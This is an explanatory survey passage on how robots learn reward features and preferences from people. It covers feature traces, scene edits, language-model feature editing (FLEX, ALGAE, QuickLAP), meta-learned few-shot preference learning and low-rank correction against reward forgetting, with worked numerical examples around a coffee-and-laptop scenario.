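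The evidence for scene edits is still preliminary, because the researchers have not yet studied how other people choose between moving the robot and moving an object. Edits also cannot teach preferences about the robot's own motion, such as its speed, and fixed objects such as a built-in stove are hard to move outside a simulation. Ngui and colleagues suggest that the point at which a person stops moving the laptop could also indicate the feature's weight, because it shows the closest acceptable distance, but they have not tested this.

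### A list of features or a learned space?

Traces, calibrated features and scene edits produce named features, while similarity questions and exploratory choices produce a space whose dimensions have no individual meaning.

| Input | What the person has to identify | Human data in the main user study | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | The feature, and where it is high and low | 10 traces per feature | One named feature |
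| Similarity questions | Nothing explicitly | 100 answers from each of 10 people | A space shared by many people |
| Exploratory choices | Nothing | About 73 choices from each of 25 people | A space shared by many people |
| Calibrated features | The feature and the context that affects it | 100 answers per feature | A named feature that depends on context |
| Scene edits | The object that matters | None so far | One named feature tied to an object |

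When one person wants to teach one missing feature, teaching a named feature takes much less effort than learning a feature space. Ten traces are enough to teach distance from a laptop, while a learned space needs hundreds of answers to be useful. A learned space becomes more worthwhile when many people share the work, or when someone cares about several things that are hard to list or trace, such as what makes a robot's head movement look excited.

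A learned space is also harder to read and edit than a list of named features. Laptop exposure may be spread over several dimensions that also depend on other things. The owner then can't just set its weight to zero when she gets a waterproof laptop. She would have to answer more comparisons and hope that they correct the right part of the reward.

A named feature can be reused in any reward that needs it, alongside features the robot learned elsewhere. A learned space is reused as a whole, and has so far proved useful for new people with the same robot in similar scenes. Having a name doesn't guarantee that a feature is good, however. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that building structure into a representation helps only if the structure is correct.

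### Should the robot learn the features before the reward?

The best evidence for teaching the representation separately comes from the simulations of SIRL and calibrated features, because they gave the competing methods equal amounts of data. In both, input about features led to better rewards than the same number of ordinary comparisons, and the resulting representations worked best when frozen. Representations learned from comparisons mostly did better when training continued on the new reward, which suggests that they were still tied to the old rewards.

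All these tests measured how well a representation supports *new* rewards. They don't show that a person with one robot and one task should begin with similarity questions. She might do better to use all 1,000 answers for comparisons about the reward she wants, and none of the experiments let the competing methods do this. CLEA's results are even weaker evidence about the order of learning, because the methods it was compared with learned their features without any human data from the study. Those results show only that human input improves a representation.

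The representation may not need its own kind of input. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to align what a robot extracts from camera images. It also notes that earlier methods, including SIRL, relied on hand-made features or on simple states such as positions. Their results may not carry over to robots that learn from images.

Features and preferences are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. People judging which trajectories are alike have to weigh features against each other, and what people try out depends partly on what they like. Only the questions for calibrated features and the edits to a scene keep features and preferences reasonably separate, and both require someone to have identified the feature or object first.

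The evidence therefore supports teaching features separately when a robot will serve many people or learn many preferences, but it doesn't support a strict rule that features must come first. FERL asks for a feature only after a person has objected to what the robot is doing, when there is good reason to think the feature matters. Bobu and colleagues suggest building up SIRL's space gradually, basing each round of questions on the features that seem important so far. A home robot will need some way to learn features later, because its owner may buy her first laptop a year after she buys the robot. A robot with a list of features can add one and keep the rest, while a robot with a learned space would have to retrain the network and probably relearn the rewards that depend on it.

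## Can the list of features be changed by talking to the robot?

A person who shouts "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" tells the robot which object matters, something it can't reliably work out from a push. The robot still has to turn her words into a feature it can measure. Researchers do this with language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text. These models can write the code for a new feature, and their training gives them common knowledge, such as the fact that coffee ruins electronics.

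### Naming the missing feature from a demonstration

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, introduced a method called ALGAE, which uses this knowledge without needing a spoken remark. It starts from a demonstration that the robot's reward can't explain:

1. The robot plans the best trajectory under its current reward.
2. A language model receives this trajectory and the person's demonstration as lists of numbers, along with a description of the task and the scene. It names one feature that explains why the demonstration is better.
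3. The model writes a short program that calculates the feature, and the robot adds it to its list.
4. The robot learns weights for the whole list from the demonstrations and plans again. If the result still differs too much from the demonstration, it goes back to step 2.

If the robot's only feature is length and the person demonstrates route B, many features could explain the detour. The language model will probably choose distance to the laptop, because keeping coffee away from a laptop is a common reason to take a longer route.

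Peng and colleagues scored the planned trajectories from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). When a simulated arm had to avoid a laptop that had moved since the demonstration, ALGAE scored 0.93. A reward learned from all 97 raw numbers in the state scored 0.38, the same as picking trajectories at random. A language model that wrote both features and weights from the task description alone scored 0.61, and such models tended to include many irrelevant features. But ALGAE did no better than the language model alone at keeping the cup away from a person.

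Peng and colleagues decided when to stop adding features by comparing trajectories on the true features, which a robot in a home would not have access to. They suggest that a person could decide instead. ALGAE also has no way to remove a feature that turns out to be wrong.

### Remarks that explain a comparison

People can also add information to a comparison by explaining their choice. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) showed people two clips of a simulated robot moving among pedestrians and asked which they preferred, with the option to say why. One explanation was that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace".

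The language model GPT-4 matches each explanation to a fixed list of features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature the person mentioned, it returns whether she approved and whether the value was high or low. The program then finds the part of the preferred clip where that value was highest or lowest. Training raises the reward there if she approved and lowers it if she did not, in addition to the usual training on her choice. This helps identify the moment that made one clip better, which ordinary comparisons don't do.

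In the user study, two groups of 20 people each answered 400 comparisons in total. The robot reached a reward of just above 0.8 when trained with explanations, compared with about 0.6 without them. GPT-4 identified the right features in about 86% of cases, judged against a human reader, but the person had never mentioned 11.5% of the features it returned.

PREDILECT doesn't change the list of features. If someone says the robot came too close to her laptop, but the list contains only people, goals and speed, GPT-4 has no suitable feature to match her remark to.

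### Three ways to edit the list

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which uses a person's remarks to edit the list of features. FLEX has a separate operation for each of three faults: missing features, features that don't matter, and features described at the wrong level of generality, such as "laptop" when the person means all electronics.

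Suppose that the robot's list contains a feature for a wooden bowl, which is irrelevant, and nothing about the laptop. After the remark "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX goes through the operations in this order:

1. **ADD.** The language model receives the task, a description of the scene, all earlier remarks, the new remark and the current list. It has to decide whether the list already covers the remark and, if not, propose one new feature. Here it proposes distance to the laptop and writes the code.
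2. **GENERALIZE.** The model first summarises the purpose of the remark in at most two sentences, for example that spilled coffee would damage the device. It then considers whether each feature should apply to a wider group of objects that share a relevant property. The scene description lists the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic. Since the purpose is to prevent water damage, the model should choose "electronic", and the feature becomes distance to electronic devices.
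3. **MASK.** For each feature, the model answers 1 if the robot needs it to calculate the reward and 0 if it doesn't. The bowl gets a 0 and leaves the list. The researchers ask about one feature at a time because this gave more consistent answers than asking about the whole list.

The order matters because each operation works on the result of the previous one. If GENERALIZE came before ADD, the new laptop feature would stay narrow until the next remark. If MASK came before GENERALIZE, it might delete an existing feature for the phone, which the remark doesn't mention, before the robot could widen it to electronics. Other orders can work, but the program would have to repeat some steps.

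The code for a distance feature can be very simple. In the example that the researchers give the model, a state has the value

φ(s) = max(0, 0.4 − d)

where d is the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the object. The value is highest directly above the object and zero beyond 0.4. Unlike a feature trace, which ends where the person thinks the arm is far enough away, this formula gets its cut-off from a programmer's example unless the language model picks another.

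The example code also averages over all matching objects, which could make the robot choose a worse route after a feature has been generalised. With weights of (−1, −1), the robot takes route B round the laptop. If two other electronic devices are in the room but far from both routes, the average exposure falls to a third of its previous value. Route A then scores −1.27 and route B −1.33, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. Adding up the exposures or using the highest one would avoid this.

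### Why demonstrations still set the weights

FLEX treats a remark about spilling coffee as evidence only about which features belong on the list, because the remark doesn't indicate how long a detour the person would accept. After each edit to the list, the robot learns the weights from demonstrations with the noisily rational model and plans a new trajectory. This requires a reward that the robot can change.

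A demonstration works better for this because it shows a trade-off. If the person takes route B, she accepts 0.3 more length for 0.7 less exposure, which suggests that exposure counts at least three-sevenths as much as length. Because the remark has already narrowed the features, the robot has fewer ways to misread the movement. However, she has to provide both a remark and a demonstration.

### How well does the editing work?

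The researchers first tested FLEX in seven navigation scenarios on a small grid, using simulated demonstrations. Each scenario started with a different faulty list and needed a different combination of edits. In a kitchen version, the remark was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove". The kitchen also had a hot kettle and an irrelevant fridge. The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list and only removes features, and with a single request to the language model for a complete new list. The table shows the average reward, where 1 is the best possible.

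| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Only removing | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

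The difference is clearest when the robot has to generalise a feature. ALGAE can add the stove as a feature, but it scored only 0.59 when the robot already had that feature and had to extend it to other heat sources. A single unneeded feature did much less harm, probably because the robot can learn from the demonstrations to give it a weight close to zero.

The remark was the same in all seven kitchen scenarios, but the correct edit widened "stove" to "heat source" in four and left "stove" unchanged in the other three. The language model had to guess, because it could not have determined the correct edit from the words alone.

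In 105 separate trials of each operation, the model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time for ADD, 5.7% for GENERALIZE and 3.8% for MASK. If these errors were independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. The high rewards suggest that many such errors do little damage, at least in simple scenes. All these experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

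### Five remarks in a row

A robot in a home will receive many remarks, and an edit that helps today may cause a problem next week. The researchers therefore simulated sequences of five remarks to a robot arm, changing the objects on the table each time. In the coffee sequence, the person wants to protect all electronics:

1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person mistakenly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl", so the robot needs to add a bowl feature.
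2. A laptop appears, and she tells the robot not to spill on it. The robot needs a laptop feature.
3. The bowl and the laptop are now in the same place, so one feature pulls the arm closer while the other pushes it away. She tells the robot to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone lies where the laptop is. The robot avoids both, although it may have no feature for the phone, and she is satisfied.
5. Someone removes the laptop, and a robot that knows only about laptops carries the coffee over the phone.

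In the fourth stage, two features again always change together. The robot behaves correctly, so the person has no reason to object, and the fault appears only after the laptop is gone.

Two similar sequences involved a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. Across all three, FLEX learned the true reward after one or two remarks and kept performing well in earlier and later stages. This suggests that it often generalised from the laptop to electronics straight away, before the phone came up. The other methods got worse as edits accumulated, because they added irrelevant features and fitted their lists too closely to the latest scene.

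Twelve people then used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features, typing five remarks to each system. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for completing the task (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated FLEX significantly higher than the removal method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). They did not find FLEX significantly easier to use than either of the other methods.

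The researchers gave each task a preference in advance, so participants did not express their own. Participants watched the robot's current movement next to the ideal one and described what should change, whereas someone at home would have to imagine the ideal movement. The motion was simulated because some competing methods made the arm move erratically. In a separate test, the researchers combined the participants' remarks with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. Nobody has yet corrected a moving physical robot through FLEX and watched it respond.

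### Generalising without rewriting the feature

A robot can also apply an old preference to new objects without changing its reward. In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a language model compares demonstrations with ordinary trajectories to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. When a phone appears in a new scene, the model matches it to the laptop from training because both play the same role. The robot then scores the scene as if the phone were a laptop and ignores objects that have no such role.

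This works better than matching objects by appearance or name. A person who has shown the robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class would want it to pack modelling clay, not a dish scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, or a toothbrush, which has a similar name. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, GIFT was 7% to 20% better than the next best method at predicting which of two trajectories a person would prefer.

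However, the right group depends on the purpose. Clay belongs with the paintbrush if the person is packing art supplies, but not if she is setting aside painting supplies. Amin and colleagues report that language models vary unpredictably in how broadly they describe a purpose. GIFT doesn't yet ask the person when it is unsure. FLEX's GENERALIZE step depends on the same kind of judgement.

### Ignoring something without deleting it

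*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to mask features before FLEX did. Given a task description, the model hid irrelevant features before a robot learned to imitate demonstrations. If the model hides an important feature, the robot can't learn from it at all.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a softer mask. Their reward is a neural network that takes an instruction and a state of 19 numbers, including the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop and the person. A language model marks which numbers matter. During training, the program adds random noise to each of the others and penalises the network if its reward changes:

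loss = demonstration loss + λ Σ |R(state with one irrelevant number changed) − R(state)|

The network therefore learns to ignore these numbers, but it can still use one if the demonstrations give strong enough evidence that it matters. This helps because the masks are imperfect. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers the model marked as relevant were irrelevant. A network that received the same instructions without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

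Vague remarks make the masks worse. If the person only says "Stay away", the model compares her demonstration with the shortest path to work out what she was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right interpretation 76.4% of the time. FLEX could probably benefit from a similarly soft approach, since its MASK step removes a feature completely and the robot may need another remark to restore it.

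### Unusual preferences and remarks about the weight

The tests of FLEX all involved preferences that most people share: keeping coffee away from electronics, candles away from paper and bowling balls away from glasses. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone may want to protect one laptop because it holds her only copy of a manuscript, and not care about the other devices in the room. If she told the robot to avoid the laptop, it would probably avoid all electronics and take unnecessary detours.

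Correcting this could be awkward because FLEX has no operation for narrowing a feature. If she says "I only meant the laptop", ADD may add nothing because "electronics" already covers laptops. MASK may then remove "electronics" as too broad, leaving the laptop unprotected. The published tests don't include such a case.

FLEX also doesn't use what a remark implies about a feature's weight. Someone who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" wants a feature the robot already has to count more. Such remarks are common in other research. The examples for a simulated arm in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) include "Move farther from the cube" and "Move slower".

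Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use such remarks to adjust the weights directly, together with a physical correction. A language model estimates which features the remark concerns, how much their weights should change, and how certain it is. Under the paper's assumptions, the best estimate of the change in a weight is

(ΔΦ + μ / σ²) / (1 / s² + 1 / σ²)

where ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the push and μ is the change in weight that the model suggests. The variance σ² is small when the model is confident, and s² is large only for features that the remark concerns. Suppose that the person pushes the arm from route A to route B and mentions the laptop, and the model suggests a change of −1. With both variances at 1, the weight on exposure changes by (−0.7 − 1) / 2 = −0.85. The weight on length hardly moves, because the remark doesn't concern it, whereas the ordinary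 correction rule changed it from −1 to −0.7.

In simulated driving and manipulation, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with physical corrections alone. But its list of features is fixed, so the robot can act on "even further away from the laptop" only if the list already includes a laptop feature.

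## How can a preference model trained on earlier tasks be adapted to a new one?

If a robot's reward function uses a list of features, a person can change it by telling the robot to keep away from her laptop. A neural reward model has no such list to change. For each new task, it usually starts from random parameters and learns from comparisons alone. PEBBLE made this more efficient, but some simulated manipulation tasks still took up to 50,000 comparisons, far more than anyone would answer.

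In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) pre-train a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, then adapt it with a small number of answers about the new task. "Few-shot" means learning from a handful of examples. The extra information comes from earlier tasks rather than from better questions, so a robot that has already learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer answers to learn to open a door.

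### What the tasks have to share

All the tasks must have the same state and action spaces, because one network has to process them all. If the state includes the positions of the robot's hand and of an object, the same network can be used for opening windows and then doors, but it could not process data from an arm with a different number of joints. The reward and the dynamics (how the scene responds to the robot's actions) can differ between tasks. For example, the robot could go from a drawer that slides to a door that swings.

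The method also needs the tasks' rewards to have something in common. Hejna and Sadigh expect that they will, because most are built from parts of other tasks' rewards. For example, the arm has to reach the handle before it can open a window, a drawer or a door.

Hejna and Sadigh adapt the reward and then train a new policy on it. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a person's comparisons to adapt the policy directly. Hejna and Sadigh argue that this would probably take more answers from the person, because learning a reward from labelled comparisons is much easier than reinforcement learning. Their experiments do not test this claim, since they include no method that adapts the policy directly.

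### Where the earlier comparisons come from

The robot needs a set of comparisons for each earlier task, but a person doesn't have to provide them. If the old recordings include rewards, a program can add up the reward in each of two clips and mark the clip with the higher total as preferred. Hejna and Sadigh made all their pre-training comparisons this way.

If the rewards are unknown but the robot still has its old policies, the program can label clips from the policy trained for the task as preferred. For a door-opening task, it would rank a clip from the door-opening policy above one from the window-closing policy. Researchers could also recover the rewards from the old behaviour or ask people.

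*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons on a much larger scale, training a general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one, a video that matches the instruction with one that doesn't, or a video with a copy that runs partly backwards. No person has to judge which clip in a pair is better.

### Training a good starting point

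Hejna and Sadigh train their preference model on the earlier comparisons with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML searches for starting parameters from which a few training steps lead to a good model for any one of the tasks. These parameters don't have to be good for any task themselves. Training one reward model on all the comparisons would be simplest, but an open window is good in one task and bad in another.

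Let ψ stand for the parameters of the reward model, and L for the cross-entropy loss on a set of comparisons. Training repeats two updates. The *inner update* practises adapting to each earlier task i:

ψᵢ = ψ − α∇L(ψ, practice comparisons from task i)

The *outer update* then improves the starting point:

ψ ← ψ − η∇ Σᵢ L(ψᵢ, other comparisons from task i)

Here, ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α and η are the step sizes. The outer update uses the loss after adaptation to change ψ, the parameters before adaptation. This requires computing how a change in ψ would affect ψᵢ, which means taking the gradient of a gradient and adds computation.

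The outer update uses different comparisons from the inner one because the robot will have to judge clips that nobody has compared. If both used the same comparisons, training could favour a starting point that only made those comparisons easy to memorise. In Hejna and Sadigh's experiments, each update used 32 comparisons per task, and training also learned the size of the inner steps.

A model with a single parameter shows what adaptation can do. Suppose that the loss on a new task is

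L(ψ) = (ψ − c)² / 2

where c is the best value for that task. The gradient is ψ − c, so a step of size 0.5 halves the distance to c. From a starting point of 0, three steps give:

| Best value for the new task | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| c = 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 1.25 |

After the same three steps, the error on the distant task is ten times as large. Four more steps would bring that error below 0.125, but only because the loss in this example is known exactly. A large network trained for many steps on a few dozen answers may fit those answers and still rank other clips incorrectly.

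If all the earlier tasks had losses of this form, the best starting point would be the average of their values of c, which ordinary training on all the tasks together would also find. MAML's starting point differs from that of ordinary training when some tasks are quicker to learn than others. Suppose that task A has the loss (ψ − 1)² and task B has the loss (ψ + 1)² / 2. Task A's gradient is twice as steep, so a single step of 0.5 reaches its best value of 1 from anywhere. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at ⅓, and one step from there leaves an error of ⅔ on task B. MAML starts at −1, which fits task A badly at first but is already the best value for task B and only one step away from the best value for task A.

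### How the robot learns the new task

After pre-training, the robot starts on the new task with a reward model but no trained policy. It then learns both together:

1. The robot acts according to its current policy, and the program stores its movements.
2. At regular intervals, the person compares a few pairs of clips. The pairs in the first session are random. Later, the program mostly chooses pairs on which three versions of the reward model disagree.
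3. The new answers join all the earlier answers about this task.
4. The reward model returns to its pre-trained parameters.
5. From there, it takes up to 40 adaptation steps on all the answers. If it still gets more than 5% of them wrong, ordinary training continues.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on past and new movements, with rewards calculated by the adapted model.

The loop repeats from step 1 until the person has answered the last question, and the policy then trains for a while longer. In most of the simulated tasks, a session of 8 to 20 questions took place every 5,000 robot steps.

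Recalculating the rewards in step 6 lets the robot reuse old movements, as in PEBBLE.

### Why return to the starting point every time?

Undoing the previous adaptation loses none of the answers, because the next adaptation uses all of them. MAML prepared only the pre-trained parameters for fast learning, so a few more steps from the adapted parameters might not work as well.

The early answers can also mislead the model, because they compare clips of a robot that can't yet do the task. In the one-parameter example, suppose the best value is −4 for the early answers but 1 for all the answers together. Three steps on the early answers take the model from 0 to −3.5, and three more towards 1 leave an error of 0.56. If the model returns to 0 before taking those last three steps, the error is only 0.125.

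Hejna and Sadigh tested a version called Init, which starts from the pre-trained parameters but never returns to them. On the simulated manipulation tasks, Init generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. In a test with a running robot, it did almost as well as the full method. The comparison shows that good initial parameters provide only part of the benefit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of returning to the pre-trained parameters, because Init also replaces the adaptation steps with a standard optimiser.

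The robot keeps a copy of the pre-trained parameters, so learning to close a door doesn't change the starting point for the next task. Adaptation can still make the model forget something the current task needs.

### Twenty times fewer questions

The main experiments used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained the reward model on ten tasks and tested it on six others. They allowed 200 questions each for closing a window and a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a target. These limits were a twentieth of the largest ones in the original PEBBLE experiments.

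The robot reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the six tasks. On every task except pressing the button, it eventually did as well as a robot trained directly on the true reward. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy with the smaller budgets. With 20 times as many answers, it did roughly as well as the new method. Halving the new method's budget again made little difference for closing the window, unlocking the door and sweeping.

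A program used the true reward to answer all of these questions without error. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need 10 to 17 minutes for 200 answers and two to three and a half hours for the 2,500 for sweeping. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that the hardest tasks still need more answers than they would like.

The twentyfold saving also leaves out the pre-training data. Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations, with the objects in different places, and each variation had 6,000 comparisons. That makes 1.5 million comparisons, which would take people over 1,200 hours to answer. The method therefore saves effort overall only if the earlier comparisons take almost no effort to collect, for example because someone has already written reward functions for those tasks.

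The tasks can also involve keeping up a behaviour rather than reaching a goal. In one test, a simulated cheetah robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds. The new method needed about 100 answers, while PEBBLE was still far from matching it after 1,000. A person can compare two clips of the cheetah running, but couldn't tell from a single frame whether it keeps to the right speed throughout a run.

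### What happened when people answered

In the first trials with human answers, one person who already knew the simulators and preference-based learning trained policies for four simulated tasks. For each task, this person trained two policies with the new method and two with PEBBLE, all at the same time.

| Task | Questions per policy | Time until the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a goal | 36 | About 22 minutes |
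| Move a two-jointed arm to a goal | 48 | About 28 minutes |
| Close a window | 64 | About 45 minutes |
| Close a door | 100 | About 1 hour |

The times include waiting for the robots to train. They also cover all four policies, so the hour for the door task included 400 questions.

The new method moved the point and the two-jointed arm closer to their goals than PEBBLE did. It also learned to close the window, which PEBBLE could not do. On the door task, however, PEBBLE made real progress without any earlier data. Hejna and Sadigh suspect that this is because the arm can close the door just by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which is a harder solution. They describe this as over-regularisation, meaning that pre-training kept the reward model too close to what it had learned from the earlier tasks.

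People also found many of the questions hard. The pairs on which the reward models disagree most may differ only by a slight change in the arm's joints, so a person can't see which is better. The researchers therefore let people skip questions, although skipped questions still counted towards the budget. They also chose more pairs at random and trained the policy for longer between sessions so that its behaviour would change more.

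Pre-training made the questions easier to answer in the window and door tasks. The person skipped fewer questions and gave more correct answers with the new method than with PEBBLE, probably because the pre-trained reward led the arm to interact with the objects. Near the end of the window task, one question from the new method showed a closed window and one that was still open, while PEBBLE's question showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The new method's questions were no easier than PEBBLE's in the task with the two-jointed arm.

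Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, then trained the two-jointed arm with 48 answers per policy. They and the first person each got better results with the new method than with PEBBLE. Performance stayed fairly good until fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, and then began to decline. If no questions were skipped, that is more than 12 wrong answers out of 48. The threshold is only a rough guide because it is based on one policy per person. All four users had technical experience, and people without it might make more mistakes.

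### Results on a real arm

Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method on a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. In one task, the arm had to move its hand to a goal, and in the other, it had to push a block five centimetres wide to a goal. The state did not include the goal's position, so the robot could learn it only through the reward.

The researchers pre-trained the reward models on 75 other goals for reaching and 16 for pushing. They trained the policies in simulation, with 200 program-generated answers for reaching and 2,000 for pushing, then transferred them to the real arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal in metres, with the spread between runs.

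| Task and goal | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 0.061 ± 0.041 | 0.105 ± 0.056 |
| Reaching, second goal | 0.056 ± 0.009 | 0.129 ± 0.067 |
| Pushing, first goal | 0.188 ± 0.175 | 0.280 ± 0.065 |
| Pushing, second goal | 0.056 ± 0.035 | 0.173 ± 0.097 |

The few-shot method got closer to all four goals, but none of the averages met the standard for success, which was ending within 2.5 centimetres of the goal for reaching and 5 centimetres for pushing. For the first pushing goal, the average miss was 19 centimetres, almost four times the width of the block, and the results varied widely. The second pushing goal was easier for both methods, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table.

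These tests required less transfer than Meta-World did because the new task differed from the earlier ones only in the goal's position. Nobody answered questions about the real arm's behaviour. The results show that a policy trained on an adapted reward can work outside the simulator to some extent, but not that a person can teach a physical robot this way.

### When earlier tasks are too different or too few

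Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one if the new task is very different from the earlier ones, but they don't give a way to recognise such a task in advance. A robot could train a second reward model from scratch on the same answers and check which model better predicts the person's next few answers. The comparison would need no extra answers, but with very little data both models might predict badly.

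The number of earlier tasks also matters, because MAML learns to adapt from examples of adaptation. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested the method with only two or three earlier tasks and 100 human answers for each. The method performed poorly on all the new tasks, even with 100 human answers about each one. Their own method did much better without any answers about the new task.

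This is a fair test of a robot whose owner has taught it only a few things, but it reveals little about how the method performs with plenty of data. Wang and colleagues put the original pre-training data at roughly ten thousand labels, whereas Hejna and Sadigh report 1.5 million comparisons. The retest used at most 300 pre-training comparisons, a five-thousandth of the 1.5 million. It also pre-trained on two or three rewards, compared with 250 in the original if each variation is counted separately. It is unclear where the method's limit lies between these extremes.

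Better questions could reduce the number of answers needed for the new task. Hejna and Sadigh recommend choosing questions that are easy to answer as well as informative. *SPEAR* (2026) does this for a vision-language model that compares the robot's behaviours in place of a person. It predicts whether the model will be able to tell two clips apart and weights the expected information gain by this prediction. For human users, the prediction would have to reflect what people can see.

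Inconsistent answers are harder to deal with because the method doesn't model individual users, so it can't distinguish a careless answer from an unusual preference. Hejna and Sadigh expect the problem to grow if many people with different styles contribute answers, and suggest modelling the users as well.

### A new task is not a new person

The method learns what the robot should achieve in a new task, such as closing a window, but it was not designed to learn how a particular person wants it done. In the trials with people, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the task's reward, so honest answers from someone who preferred a slow, quiet movement to a faster one could have counted as mistakes. The comparisons used to train *Robometer* similarly teach it to recognise progress and success, and a robot that delivers the coffee has succeeded whether it went over the laptop or round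 it.

The mathematics would also work with people in place of tasks. Each earlier "task" would then be one person's answers about carrying a cup, and MAML would search for initial parameters from which the model can learn a new person's reward with only a few answers. The cheetah experiment comes closest to this, because the running speeds could also be different people's preferences for the same task.

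*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a reward model for language models to new users, treating each user as a task. The reward is a weighted sum of two learned base rewards. A new user's answers change only the two weights, which start from values learned with MAML. In one dataset, where each person had rated responses in about six conversations, this method predicted new users' choices correctly 64.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a single reward model shared by everyone and 63.1% for learning each user's weights without MAML. With so little data per person, using one model for everyone worked better than learning each user's weights from scratch.

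The gain over a shared model is small, and preferences about text may differ from preferences about a robot's movements. Data may be the bigger obstacle for a robot, because a program can generate millions of comparisons for a window-closing task from one hand-written reward, but it can't generate the preferences of hundreds of different people that way.

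## How can a reward model take on a new preference without forgetting the task?

Training a robot's reward model on a few answers about how to do a task can damage its reward for the task itself. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) call this *catastrophic reward forgetting* in *FLoRA*. They started with a reward model for a simulated arm that closes a drawer. They then fine-tuned it by training the whole network further on 200 comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. Afterwards, the network gave high rewards only in a narrow region of the possible states and actions. A robot that maximises this reward learns to avoid the left side of the drawer, but it may push against the table instead of closing the drawer.

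### Why answers about the laptop don't protect the delivery

Suppose that a reward network gives 5 for delivering the coffee and subtracts the length of the route. Route A scores 4.0, route B scores 3.7, and standing still scores 0. The owner then compares routes with her laptop in mind, and all of them reach her desk. If G is the reward for delivery and exposure gets a weight of −1, the difference between the routes is

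R(B) − R(A) = (G − 1.3 − 0.1) − (G − 1.0 − 0.8) = 0.4

G cancels out, so the network predicts her answers equally well whatever the value of G. With G = 5, route B scores 3.6 and the robot carries the coffee around the laptop, but with G = 1, route B scores −0.4 and the robot scores higher by standing still.

In a weighted sum with a separate term for delivery, these answers would leave G at 5, because changing it doesn't reduce the loss. In a neural network, the same parameters help calculate both the value of delivery and the penalty for exposure. When training changes them to fit the answers about the laptop, G changes too, and no answer corrects the change. Good initial parameters from MAML reduce the amount of training a new task needs, but G can still change.

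Policies can forget in a similar way. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models consistently lost some of their earlier abilities after supervised fine-tuning on new tasks, including one in which a simulated robot learned to pick up a can.

One remedy is to train on the old and new comparisons together. But the robot may no longer have the original data, and there can be a lot of it. Marta and colleagues trained their original reward models on 500 to 20,000 comparisons.

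### A small correction to a frozen network

FLoRA instead leaves the original network unchanged and learns a correction to it. It borrows this technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from work on language models. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. FLoRA adds a second product:

output = Wx + (α/r)BAx

W stays frozen, and training on the new comparisons changes only the matrices A and B. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B maps these to all the outputs. The number r is the *rank* of the correction, and α sets its strength.

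A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. At rank 4, A and B together have 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers, 1/32 as many. The experiments used rank 16, which gives 8,192 numbers for a layer this size.

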